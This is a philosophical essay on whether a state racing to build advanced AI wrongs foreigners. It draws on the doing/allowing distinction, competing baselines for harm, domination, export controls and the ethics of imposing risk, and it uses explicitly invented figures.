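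These philosophers broadly agree that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Quinn's reason is that people have a special say over their own bodies. If anyone could injure a man whenever others would gain more than he lost, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replies that this does not explain why rights against harm should come first, since we could just as well give priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to fill the gap by arguing that for my body to be mine, other people must not damage it for their own purposes or be able to demand that I use it whenever they need help. A constraint against doing harm gives me the first protection, and a permission to allow harm gives me the second.

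James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who means to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith. Quinn answered that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how much to blame someone who had no justification. A police officer needs less justification than a neighbour to enter your house, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

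Frances Kamm supports the distinction with a simple case. Five people are on each branch of a trolley track, and a bystander controls the switch. Five will die whatever she does. If killing were no worse than letting die, she would be free to turn the trolley, but clearly she must leave it alone.

### Whether victims have a reason to care

A natural objection to the distinction between doing and allowing harm is that it should matter to the victim but does not. If an avalanche buries a hiker, he loses the same life whether a stranger set it off or watched it fall and did not dig him out. He also had no reason beforehand to prefer one death to the other. Yet many people believe that a driver must give up her own life rather than run him over, but need not give it up to rescue him, and a distinction that can require someone to die ought to matter to somebody.

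An AI race raises the same difficulty. A Kenyan would lose exactly as much if a runaway AI system killed her as if the natural virus in the earlier example did, so she might wonder why a government should worry more about the AI.

Quinn and Woollard can reply that people care about more than how they die. They also have an interest in not being available for others to use, and they lose that status if others may kill them whenever the gains are large enough. The objector may think this circular, because it assumes that killing is a special kind of wrong. Kamm replies that someone you let die loses only the life he would have had with your help, so he has a weaker claim to it against you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Scheffler argues that nobody can follow moral requirements without taking special responsibility for what she herself does.

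There are also practical reasons for the distinction, which the objection does not undermine. Everyone can follow a rule against harming strangers, but no one can rescue everyone. The rule also reduces the temptation to create an emergency and then claim that someone has to be sacrificed. These reasons seem stronger for states than for individuals, because states can do more damage and can more easily create the emergencies they use as excuses.

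Giving up the distinction between doing and allowing harm would not obviously help a state that races. If letting foreigners die is as serious as killing them, the state owes foreigners much more help than it now gives. If killing them is only as serious as letting them die, racing is a case of unequal aid, which was already hard to defend on the original figures.

### Whether a government can merely allow harm

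In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm might hold for individuals and still fail for governments. They begin with a study that found that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders, though John Donohue and Justin Wolfers, among others, reject the evidence. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that if the study were right, a state without the death penalty would be condemning many innocent people to death, and could not excuse itself by saying that it had only failed to act.

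Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a government always has some policy. If it imprisons murderers instead of executing them, it has chosen one package of penalties over another. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a homeowner's air, it has given the factory a right to pollute. They imagine an absolute monarch who writes the whole criminal law and then, when her subjects kill one another, claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. Her claim is absurd, because her rules helped determine how many people would be killed. They add that the usual reasons for treating omissions leniently do not apply to officials. A private person who had to prevent every harm would have little freedom left, but officials lose no freedom when citizens ask them to act against rape or domestic violence.

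In reply, Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special moral duties but objects to extending the point from civil regulation to punishment. An execution is a purposeful killing, whereas a government that fails to deter murder is at most knowing or reckless. She gives the example, quoted by Lee (2011) in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, of a mother who does not protect her child from a boyfriend who murders the child. The mother had a duty to protect the child, so she cannot defend herself by calling her failure an omission. But she is not guilty of intentional murder unless she wanted the child to die.

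This reply offers little defence to a state in an AI race. AI policy is mostly regulation, and Steiker does not dispute the premise about government in that area. Her distinction also does not separate building a fatal system from failing to stop a company that builds one, since the government would not be aiming to kill foreigners in either case.

Lee finds a different mistake in Sunstein and Vermeule's argument. They show that a government cannot avoid acting, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the distinction between acting and not acting. A government acts when it sets the penalty for murder, but the murderer starts the sequence of events that kills the victim. When a government executes someone, it starts a new sequence. Lee also thinks that their argument proves too much. Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths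 over the next decade to the repeal. On Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning, the federal government seems to have killed all those people. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* (Hosein 2011) also defends the distinction for states, and *Killing in Good Conscience* warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify state injustices other than executions.

Lee seems right that governments can allow harm without doing it. The United States is not responsible for the murder rate in Nairobi, because it does not write Kenya's laws. But the point about the monarch still applies to the companies that a state governs. The United States writes the laws for American AI companies, and when it permits a dangerous product it decides who will bear the danger. It makes no difference that some of the victims live abroad, just as it would make no difference if the factory's smoke crossed a border.

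### What a racing state might do

The clearest way for a state to do harm is to build the AI itself. Suppose a government laboratory trains a system that escapes control and kills people abroad. Foot would say that the state started the sequence. Quinn would agree, because he counts an object's action as well as the agent's own, and so would Woollard if a complete chain of substantial facts runs from the laboratory to the victims. The state would still have done harm even if the catastrophe was unlikely, just as a poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has killed her victim if he dies. Woollard thinks the position of machine designers depends partly on conventions that do not yet exist, which leaves some doubt about systems that choose their own targets. But we would hardly excuse someone who bred a dangerous animal and let it loose on the grounds that the animal chose whom to bite.

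Subsidies are less clear, because a company stands between the state and the harm. If the company would have stopped work without the money, the state has kept the sequence going, which Foot counts as doing harm. If the company would have built the same system with private money, the subsidy may have changed only when the system was built. It also matters whether the company is acting for the state. McMahan allows that one agent can act on another's behalf, or that two can act as a team. A firm that builds a model to a defence ministry's specifications looks like part of a team with the state, but a firm that receives a general tax credit for research does not.

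Removing a safety rule is like taking away a safety net, and philosophers disagree about whether removing such a barrier does harm or allows it. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count every such removal as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless counts every one as allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put these removals in a category of their own, less serious than doing harm but more serious than merely allowing it. McMahan thinks removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and if it either was not yet working or needed more from him to keep working. In one of his cases, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net under him. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him, but if the firefighter moves it to catch five other people, he only lets the man die.

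A government that repeals its own AI safety law would pass McMahan's test, because it made the law and has to keep enforcing it. A national government that strikes down a province's safety law would fail, because it has removed a barrier that another government made. The test seems too lenient on repeal, though. The firefighter was helping a man escape a fire that someone or something else had started, whereas a racing state is urging on the very companies that the safety law restrains from endangering people.

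Declining to regulate looks like allowing harm, since the companies start the sequence and the state fails to stop them. Quinn's train example suggests that it can be worse than that. One government may leave companies alone because it lacks the expertise to write good rules. Another may do so because it wants them to reach AGI first, in which case the companies serve its aims as the train serves its passenger's. Quinn would ask whether the government would object if someone else stopped them. A government that opposes other people's attempts to restrain its companies, as Trump did when he rejected global regulation, clearly would. Companies make their own decisions, unlike trains, so Quinn might not have taken his idea this far, but a government that backs its companies to win is still more than a bystander.

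Refusing to sign a treaty harms nobody by itself. A state that refuses and keeps building AI does harm by building it, while a state that refuses and builds nothing only fails to help restrain the others.

A case falls between doing and allowing harm when a state has already built something dangerous and a treaty would help contain it. The philosopher Hanna discusses a poisoner who put a lethal dose in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it. If she can't both warn him and save five strangers from drowning, she must warn him, so failing to warn him is worse than ordinary allowing. But she may not drive over an unconscious man who is blocking the road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea, so failing to warn is not as serious as killing. A state that has already created a danger therefore has a stronger duty to contain it than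 other states do, and less excuse for refusing a treaty that would help.

### "If we do not build it, they will"

Proponents of racing often say that if their country does not build advanced AI, a rival will. They may mean that any catastrophe would happen anyway, or that racing makes a catastrophe less likely. Only the second claim is much of a defence.

Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the man, and Hans's availability does not make what Franz did any less wrong. If it were a good excuse, it would excuse whichever of them did the killing, since Hans could say the same about Franz.

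In another of her cases, Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits across the street to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead. A racing state may also be able to influence its rival, though it need not use force. It could offer to stop if the rival stops, and its own racing may be one reason the rival races. So it cannot treat the rival's behaviour as fixed.

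A rival that builds a dangerous system will not necessarily cause a catastrophe, either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each country's system has an independent 3% chance of killing everyone. If only the rival builds, the risk is 3%. If both build, it is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%. By building too, the second country nearly doubles the risk and adds about 228 million expected foreign deaths. It would add none only if its system failed in exactly the same circumstances as the rival's, perhaps because both had the same flaw.

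The argument that racing reduces the danger is much better. A careful country might gain a big enough lead for the rival to give up, or might use its own system to defend everyone against the rival's. Suppose the careful country's system has only a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the rival goes ahead as before, the combined risk is about 4%. To break even, the careful country has to reduce the risk from the rival's system from 3% to about 2%. If it does better than that, people in bystander nations are safer too, and the government does not need to favour its citizens to justify racing.

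Even then, the state might cause deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Its position would be closer to that of a bystander who turns a trolley away from five people and towards one. Most people think this is permissible, although Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the case, later decided it was wrong. The state's action is easier to justify in one way, because it endangers the same people it protects.

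So a government that argues "they will" should say what its own participation prevents, and needs evidence that the rival is racing. Franz might plead that he took his job to smuggle prisoners out. That could be a good defence, but he would have to show that he had saved some.

### Whether restraint harms citizens

Someone might use the distinction to argue against restraint. In the earlier example, a state that does not race leaves its people facing a war that racing would have made less likely, and 7 million of them die in expectation. If this counts as doing harm to them, then the state does harm whichever policy it chooses, like the trolley driver.

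On Foot's account, a state that shows restraint has not harmed the citizens an enemy then kills, since the enemy starts the sequence and the state only fails to prevent it. Sunstein and Vermeule would put less weight on this distinction, and they point out that refusing to go to war often leads to deaths, as fighting does. But their approach treats all lives equally, as Steiker observes, so it again requires comparing total deaths, which are 7 million under restraint and 82 million under racing. A government cannot use their argument to treat restraint as killing and then count only its own dead.

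Lee gives a better reason to worry about restraint. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters most between strangers, and weakens when one person has a duty to protect the other, as a state has towards its citizens. In his example, a prison guard offers to free Sophie's five children if she shoots another prisoner, Bruno. If she refuses, the children stay in prison, where they may well die. Lee doubts that Sophie can settle the matter by saying she would be killing Bruno but only letting her children die.

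But like McMahan, he is sure that a parent may not kill someone for organs to save his own children, so even a strong duty to protect people does not give general permission to kill for their sake. Lee makes the choice harder by supposing that Bruno has murdered Sophie's husband or one of her children, but bystander nations have done nothing like that.

A ban on private development is a harder case than cancelling a government project. On McMahan's test, someone who removes protection that someone else provided may be doing harm, and companies might already be supplying AI defences that the ban would remove. But in the earlier case, a mother poisons her neighbour's well to stop the raiders. If her husband takes the poison from her before she can use it, the raiders kill the child and he does not, because she had no right to protect the child in that way.

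This comparison assumes that racing wrongs the neighbours. If it does not, a ban takes away a defence that citizens were entitled to, and the government needs a stronger justification for it. Either way, the husband still has a duty to protect his child, and must try to hide the child or fetch help. A state that holds back from racing likewise owes its citizens whatever other protection it can find, such as stronger conventional defences or an agreement with its rival.

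## Whether losing a technology race harms the losers

A runaway AI system would harm the people it killed, whichever state built it. But a country can also lose an AI race without anyone dying. Its companies might lose customers to foreign AI, or its government might have to do what the winner wants. In such cases, how far the winner may favour its own citizens depends on whether it has harmed foreigners or only kept a benefit to itself.

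### Choosing a baseline

Joel Feinberg says in *Harm and Self-Interest* that a person suffers harm when someone invades one of his interests, and that he has an interest in anything through which he stands to gain or lose. To decide whether he has lost, we have to compare his situation with another, which philosophers call the baseline.

Imagine what an AI race might do to the Philippines, where many people work in call centres for foreign companies. Suppose the average income there is 100 before the race and 110 ten years later, because AI has taken over much of the call-centre work but has also made many goods cheaper. With some more invented figures, the effect of the race looks like this:

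| Baseline | Average income on that baseline | Effect of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Before the race | 100 | Gain of 10 |
| Nobody races, and AI develops more slowly | 115 | Loss of 5 |
| Racing states offer fair terms of trade and access to AI | 130 | Loss of 20 |

If slower development would have produced an income of 105 instead of 115, the race would have been a benefit on that baseline too. Averages also obscure individual losses. A call-centre worker whose income falls from 100 to 60 has surely lost something, however well other Filipinos have done.

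Comparing people's lives with how they were before is simple but misses some harms. As Perry (2003) recounts in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Feinberg imagined someone wrongfully detaining a model so that she cannot enter the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. She is no worse off than she was the day before, but her captor has obviously harmed her. Feinberg therefore asked how well off she would have been if he had left her alone.

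This counterfactual test has problems of its own. If two people separately start fires that join up and burn down a house, the test implies that neither harmed the owner, because the other fire alone would have destroyed the house. If a careless taxi driver breaks her passenger's leg and he therefore misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board, she seems to have harmed him, although the accident saved his life. Perry concludes that harm means making someone worse off than before, and that the counterfactual test is often better for working out how much compensation to pay.

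The test can also find harm where there is none. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman not buying Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if Batman had bought them, but Batman has not harmed him.

An AI race resembles the two fires, since either racer's AI might have put the Filipino workers out of a job. That is a reason to ask how the workers would have fared if nobody had raced, which is like removing both fires, but nobody knows what that world would have been like. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that this kind of problem is common. In most ordinary cases of harm, he claims, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been.

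Feinberg also described a doctor who, through negligence, improves her patient's condition less than she should have. The patient is better off than he was before, and better off than if she had done nothing. Feinberg still thought she had harmed him, because she owed him proper treatment. The fair-terms baseline for the Philippines also measures harm against what is owed, so anyone who uses it to accuse a racing state of harm must first explain what that state owes Filipinos.

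### Why winning a fair contest is usually no wrong

Feinberg thought the harms that matter to the law are wrongful ones. On his analysis, a person wrongfully harms another by setting back their interests intentionally, recklessly or negligently, without excuse or justification, and in violation of their rights. Perry thinks these conditions determine whether someone is to blame for a harm, not whether a harm occurred. On either view, a person can set back somebody's interests without wronging them.

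John Stuart Mill made a similar point about competition in *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever succeeds in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession gains from the disappointment of others. Mill thought the losers had no right to protection from this kind of suffering, because mankind is better off if people pursue their aims without being deterred by it. He thought society should interfere only if the winner uses "fraud or treachery, and force".

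Recent philosophers use rights to explain why losing a competition need not wrong the loser. *Competition Wrongs* (Cornell 2020) quotes Arthur Ripstein's example of someone who builds a better mousetrap and takes a competitor's customers, to whom the competitor had no right. Ripstein adds that a restaurant may suffer when the hotel next door closes, but the hotel's owner has not wronged it. The restaurant's position is closer to that of the Filipino workers, who never competed with American AI companies but depended on business that those companies took away. Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes, each of whom may try to win although somebody else must then lose.

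The economist and judge Richard Posner distinguished opening a petrol station opposite a competitor's from destroying the competitor's pumps. For a state in an AI race, selling better AI than its rival is like opening the station, and sabotaging the rival's data centres is like destroying the pumps.

Cornell accepts that most competitive losses are not wrongs, but argues that an act can wrong someone without violating their rights. His example is Leroy Azar, a former employee of a Florida property company called Lehigh, who followed its customers and persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him. Federal law allowed them to cancel within three days, so Lehigh had no right to keep them. A court nevertheless held Azar liable for interfering with Lehigh's business, and most people would understand why the company resented him. So even if a racing state's competitors had no right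 to their customers, that does not show that the state treated them properly.

### The dispute between Pogge and Risse

Mill noticed that some conflicts of interest come from bad institutions. Pogge thinks that much of world poverty comes from them too, and that rich countries harm the poor by imposing those institutions on them. As Patten explains in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, one of Pogge's complaints is that world trade rules let rich countries keep high tariffs and farm subsidies while poor countries have to open their markets.

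Risse's case against Pogge depends on which baseline to use. Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, considers three:

- **The past.** In 1820, 75% of people lived on less than a dollar a day, in adjusted prices, compared with slightly more than 20% when Risse was writing. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years in the second half of the twentieth century. On this baseline, the global order seems to have helped the poor enormously.
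- **A world that Europeans never conquered.** Risse thinks we have no idea how such a world would have turned out. Researchers can estimate how Poland would have done outside the European Union by looking at similar countries, but there is no second world to compare with this one.
- **A state of nature in which people share resources fairly.** This could show that things are not as they should be, but it could not show who is to blame.

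Risse concludes that only the past is a usable baseline, and that Pogge is therefore wrong.

Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, accepts that averages have improved. He points out that about 2.5 billion people lived on less than two dollars a day in both 1987 and 2004, although their share of the world's population fell from 50% to 39%. But his main reply is that his baseline is how the poor would fare under a just global order. He considers an order unjust if it leaves human rights unfulfilled when a reasonably possible alternative would fulfil them.

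To show that improvement is not enough, Pogge imagines someone defending American slavery in 1845 by saying that slaves were better fed than before and made up a shrinking share of the population. Even if this were true, it would not weaken a slave's claim to freedom. Risse had expected a similar objection based on racial segregation in the American South. He answered that segregation gave one group an inferior status within a single society and had identifiable perpetrators. Pogge thinks the same is true of the world economy, except that it gives no group an inferior legal status. He thinks this difference matters little, because slavery would be no better if anyone who failed to repay a debt could be enslaved.

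Pogge and Risse could agree on every fact about poverty and still disagree about whether the global order harms the poor. Pogge seems right that a history of improvement cannot justify an unjust practice. But the slavery example does not show that the global order is unjust, because we already know that slaves have a right to be free, and the dispute here is over what rich countries owe poor ones.

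Risse also seems to use a moral baseline of his own in other work. According to Finnin's *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, Risse thinks the global order does harm the poor to the extent that it fails to explore ways of helping them build institutions. A failure to help can be a harm only if we compare how the poor fare with how they would fare if they got the help they were owed.

Patten argues that Pogge's baseline for judging harm is ambiguous. It could be fair rules, whatever their results, or rules that ensure nobody needlessly goes without essential goods. On the first reading, suppose that 18 million people a year die of poverty-related causes and that only 2 million would die under fair rules. The unfair rules then cause 16 million deaths a year, which even a libertarian would find it hard to deny is harm. Patten does not believe the figure of 16 million, because poor countries'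 own governments cause much of their poverty. On the second reading, rich countries harm the poor whenever they needlessly fail to provide essential goods, so the duty not to harm becomes much like a duty to help.

Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, raises an objection that does not depend on the baseline. He grants for the sake of argument that rich states harm the poor, but denies that this means their citizens do. In his example, a local strongwoman, Angela, collects taxes and provides schools and health care, but also uses some of the money to hire people to push a rock onto a boarding house for the poor. Angela and her helpers are murderers, but the taxpayers are not, even if they foresaw what she would do. This is plausible, and it would protect most American or Chinese citizens from the charge that they harm foreigners by paying taxes to a racing state,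 but it would not protect their governments, which are in Angela's position.

Patten's distinction suggests a way to choose a baseline for an AI race. When a state only competes, we should ask how other people would have fared if nobody had raced, because the state does not owe them any particular result. When a state makes rules that other people cannot escape, it is not leaving them alone, so we can reasonably compare their lives with how they would go under fair rules. A racing state might do both, first by outcompeting other countries and then by using its lead to dictate the terms on which they can trade or use AI.

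### Lost markets and income

The Filipino workers have suffered a setback compared with a world in which nobody raced, and for some of them it is a bad one. Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests, such as health and enough money to live on, from ulterior interests, such as producing a book or building a dream house. People need their welfare interests met whatever else they want, so a worker who can no longer feed her family has lost more than a company that has to give up its plans to expand.

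Even so, the company that took her work has not wronged her by offering its customers something better. She does have a claim to help, first from her own government and perhaps also from the states that profited. The rest of the shortfall is the gap between the 115 that Filipinos would have had without a race and the 130 they would have had on fair terms. This gap is a withheld benefit if the racing state only keeps its best technology at home. It becomes a harm if the state uses its lead to impose trade rules that shut out Filipino businesses, because the state is then restricting what Filipinos may do.

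Someone could object that AI might cause much larger losses than any Mill had in mind. A candidate who fails one examination can take another, but if AI could do most paid work, people might have no other job to look for. Bart Engelen defends a "Harm Account", on which competitions for goods that everyone has reason to want, such as financial security and education, predictably harm people even though they can also be fair and useful. Mill denied losers a right to protection because competition serves the general interest, so if an AI race left most of mankind worse off, his argument would give no reason to dismiss the losers' complaint.

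### Lost security

Domination means being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him may live comfortably, but he has to stay in his master's favour and has no protection if the master changes his mind. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have this kind of power over other countries. Even if it never threatened them, their governments would still have to consider what it would tolerate before making any important decision.

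The usual defence of competition fails in a race for a decisive strategic advantage. In a passage that Cornell quotes, Ripstein says that losing a fair contest, however badly, "does not amount to the despotism of the winner over the loser". That is true of Mill's examination, where the top candidate gains no power to give the others orders, but the winner of this race would gain the power to rule the losers as a despot.

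An AI race could harm Kenyans even though Kenya already cannot defend itself against the United States or China. Weak countries get some protection because strong ones restrain each other. If one state could defeat all the others together, that protection would disappear, and Kenyans would be less secure than they were before the race or would have been without it. The rival's citizens would lose even more if their country's nuclear deterrent no longer worked.

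Power may harm people even if its holder never uses it, though this is less obvious. A tenant whose landlord can evict her tomorrow without giving a reason is worse off than one with a secure lease, even if he never evicts her, because she cannot make plans and will hesitate to complain about the roof. This kind of security seems to be one of Feinberg's welfare interests, since people need it for almost anything else they want to do.

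Proponents of racing can better reply that if their country does not gain this power, an authoritarian rival will. Some bystander nations might well prefer American domination to Chinese domination. But if the purpose of racing is to prevent domination, the winner can stop once it is secure from its rival, or put its power under treaties and foreign inspection. If it keeps unchecked power, it does to other countries what it feared its rival would do. The rival's government may have no complaint about losing the ability to bully its neighbours, but bystander nations do have a complaint, because they were not bullying anyone.

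A racing state harms other nations if it dominates them, and the harm is wrongful when those nations are bystanders to the race. A lead that protects the state without letting it dictate to others does not harm them.

### Lost lives

Killing people makes them worse off than they were before, and in almost every case worse off than if nobody had raced. No fair terms between countries would allow killing them, and the right not to be killed is about as secure as any right. So the deaths an AI race causes are harms on every baseline.

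A race might also save lives, for example by speeding up the discovery of new medicines. Suppose an AI-made medicine cures a Kenyan of a fatal disease, and a runaway AI system kills her ten years later. She has lived longer than she would have without the race, so on the counterfactual test the race has not harmed her overall. Feinberg encouraged this way of thinking by saying that a person's interests add up to a single overall interest. Perry disagrees, and the case of the taxi passenger suggests that he is right, because a broken leg is a harm even to a man who has just missed a fatal flight. In the same way, the Kenyan's death is still a harm even though the medicine benefited her.

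People who survive a race that raised their risk of death are a harder case, because nobody has yet shown that they have lost anything.

### Chips and medicines

Export controls are a good test of the line between harming and not helping, because they withhold a benefit but can do real damage to the country that loses it. Suppose the United States stops its companies from selling advanced chips to China, roughly the policy that Anthropic wants it to apply more strictly. China's AI companies are worse off than if they could buy the chips, and worse off than before if they used to buy them. But they have no more right to American chips than Robin has to golf clubs. The American companies that want to sell may have a complaint, but a government may decide what its own companies sell to a rival.

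This verdict depends on how the controls work. If American officials persuade the Netherlands to stop a Dutch company from selling chip-making machines to China, they are acting rather like Azar, who persuaded other people to withdraw from deals they were free to leave. They may have a better excuse, if they fear what the Chinese army would do with the chips. If they threaten the Netherlands instead, they are closer to the man who detains the model, because they are forcibly keeping a competitor out of the contest. Remotely disabling chips that Chinese hospitals had already bought would clearly be harm.

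The purpose of withholding technology also matters. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell locks to his neighbours only withholds a benefit, unless he refuses so that he can burgle them. Similarly, export controls meant to protect a state from attack are easier to defend than controls meant to secure lasting power over everyone else. In the second case, the main wrong is the domination, and the controls are a means to it.

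Suppose that an American company uses AI to design a cheap cure for malaria, and the government will not let it sell the cure abroad. A child with malaria in Kenya is no worse off than before the race, or than if nobody had raced, because in either case she would have had no cure. She is worse off only than she would be under fair terms. So the government has not harmed her, although withholding the cure might lead to many more deaths than cutting off China's chips would have.

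It seems more reasonable to conclude from this that withholding a benefit can be very wrong than that the distinction between harms and withheld benefits is a bad one. Selling chips to a rival may endanger the seller, but selling a malaria cure to Kenya endangers nobody, and Patten mentions the familiar objection that property rights cannot override a duty to perform easy rescues. Even if a government may put its citizens first when giving aid, that does not excuse withholding the cure, since its citizens lose nothing when a Kenyan child recovers. If the race has also exposed that child to a risk of catastrophe, she may have a further claim to a share of the race's benefits.

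A government can go from refusing help to causing harm. Suppose that a Kenyan laboratory finds the same cure independently, and the United States uses trade sanctions to stop it from producing the drug. The child would have recovered if the United States had left Kenya alone, so the United States can no longer say that it only failed to help her.

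## Whether imposing a risk wrongs people who are never hurt

In the example with stipulated figures, racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, so there is a 99% chance that the added risk kills no one. If a government raced and no disaster followed, it could argue that it had wronged none of the billions of foreigners it put at risk, since none of them were hurt. If that is right, the limits on harming foreigners would count against racing only in the futures where the added risk leads to disaster.

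### An empty chamber

Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette with the gun aimed at a sleeping person's head. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because it causes neither injury nor fear. It still seems to violate the sleeper's rights. The man's enjoyment could not justify it, a witness would have been entitled to use force to stop him, and a court could punish him. Many philosophers conclude that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

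Others think that people are wronged only if they are actually harmed. On this view the man is reckless and may deserve punishment, but the sleeper has no complaint of his own because he has lost nothing. According to Kenneth Simons in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews by legal scholars, Judith Jarvis Thomson held the related view that a person's duty depends on the facts as they turn out, not on the evidence beforehand.

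A medical example by Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, counts against the view that a risk wrongs only the people it hurts. Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If she gives him drug B and he recovers, she chose the best drug, judged by the facts. John would still be right to be furious when he found out about the risk she took.

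The view that only actual harm wrongs people also has the strange result that nobody could complain about an AI race afterwards, because either humanity will be extinct or the race will have killed nobody. A defender of the view could reply that Kenyans may object in advance to a policy that might wrong them. But then the risk itself is a reason to object, before anyone knows whether the harm will happen.

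### What the survivors might have lost

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks that pure risk can wrong people by reducing their autonomy, even if they never learn of it. He compares imposing such a risk to laying a trap. A walker can no longer safely step where the trap is, so she has fewer acceptable options, even if she would never have stepped there. In the same way, a drunk driver reduces what people near him can safely do. Rowe's *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* traces this idea to Joseph Raz, who thought that people need enough options to direct their own lives.

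Anthony Sebok, in Jotwell (2013), objects that risk "limits" a person's options only metaphorically. Simons makes the objection more concrete with the case of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and none of the patient's choices makes this more likely. The surgeon has therefore not closed off any particular option, but he has surely wronged the patient.

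The risk of a runaway AI system is like the sponge, because a Kenyan can't avoid it by moving house or staying indoors. Oberdiek could answer that the race makes every one of her options slightly less safe, but then she has lost safety, and there is little reason to mention options. His account fits the risk of war better, because war makes some places more dangerous than others.

A simpler explanation is that gambling with people's lives disrespects them. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, suggests that someone who believes in constraints (moral bars on harming people even for a greater good) could say that it may be disrespectful to seriously endanger a person's life, although nobody owes anyone a guarantee of safety. This would explain the sleeper's complaint without identifying anything he lost. It also fits Quinn's idea that people have a special say over their own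 bodies, but it leaves open how much risk is too much.

A government cannot rely on its own optimism to decide how large a risk it is imposing. Oberdiek thinks people should judge a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would gather, so a driver who never checks his brakes cannot excuse himself by saying that he thought they worked. He adds that they should describe the risk in its gravest form. For a coal miner in West Virginia, the relevant figure is the risk to miners, not the lower risk to everyone who lives in coal country. Simons asks how narrowly to define the group, since careless miners face a higher risk still. Oberdiek's basic point still seems right, because if an AI race might lead to a war in East Asia, the average risk to all foreigners understates the danger to people in South Korea.

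### Toast, and other everyday risks

A right against all risk would forbid nearly everything. Making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but the neighbour has no right to stop it. David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's rights, but thinks a good enough reason can justify the infringement, as when a dying man takes medicine that belongs to someone else. Martin Smith replies that if wanting toast is a good enough reason to override a right, the right cannot be worth much.

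**Ignoring very small risks.** Perhaps people have a right only against risks above some cut-off, say one in 500,000. That would allow making toast, but Smith shows that it would also allow some kinds of Russian roulette. If the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, the sleeper's risk is one in 600,000, but it would still be outrageous to pull the trigger.

A cut-off for each person's risk also ignores how many people are at risk. Smith borrows a case from McCarthy in which a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one in a thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The river risk falls below the cut-off for each person, but if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that somebody will be harmed. In Tenenbaum's more extreme case,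 driving to the shops would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Driving is obviously impermissible, even though each person's chance of being the victim is only about one in 7 billion.

The stipulated risk from racing, one in a hundred, is far too large to ignore. It is about the risk of playing Russian roulette with a revolver picked at random from 17, only one of which is loaded. Even a tenth of a percentage point would match the risk to the neighbour with the pond. A proponent of racing could argue that the true figure is much lower, perhaps one in a million. Then, unlike in the river case, almost certainly nobody would die, but the expected number of foreign deaths would still be 7,850.

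Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may ignore a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson think that the most extreme risks should never be ignored. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, disagrees. He imagines choosing between two grocery shops when the road to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings. A driver on that road is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and so set off a nuclear war. It would be absurd to choose a shop on that basis. But Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even very remote possibilities seriously undermines rational decision-making. A risk can also look negligible merely because someone has divided it into parts. A government could list a thousand ways in which AI might kill everyone, find each too unlikely to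 worry about, and overlook a serious combined danger.

**Permitting normal risks.** Robert Nozick suggested that mining, trains and driving differ from Russian roulette because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives. Custom is a poor test, however, because being a cherished tradition would not make Russian roulette any better, nor would making toast be worse if few people owned toasters. AI companies might soon be able to call a reckless way of building AI normal simply because they all did it.

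Another of Smith's tests is whether the harm would be a normal outcome, meaning one that needs no special explanation. Smith proposes that we have a right against such harms, even if they are improbable. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so the gun going off would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, that would need explaining, perhaps by faulty wiring and nobody raising the alarm.

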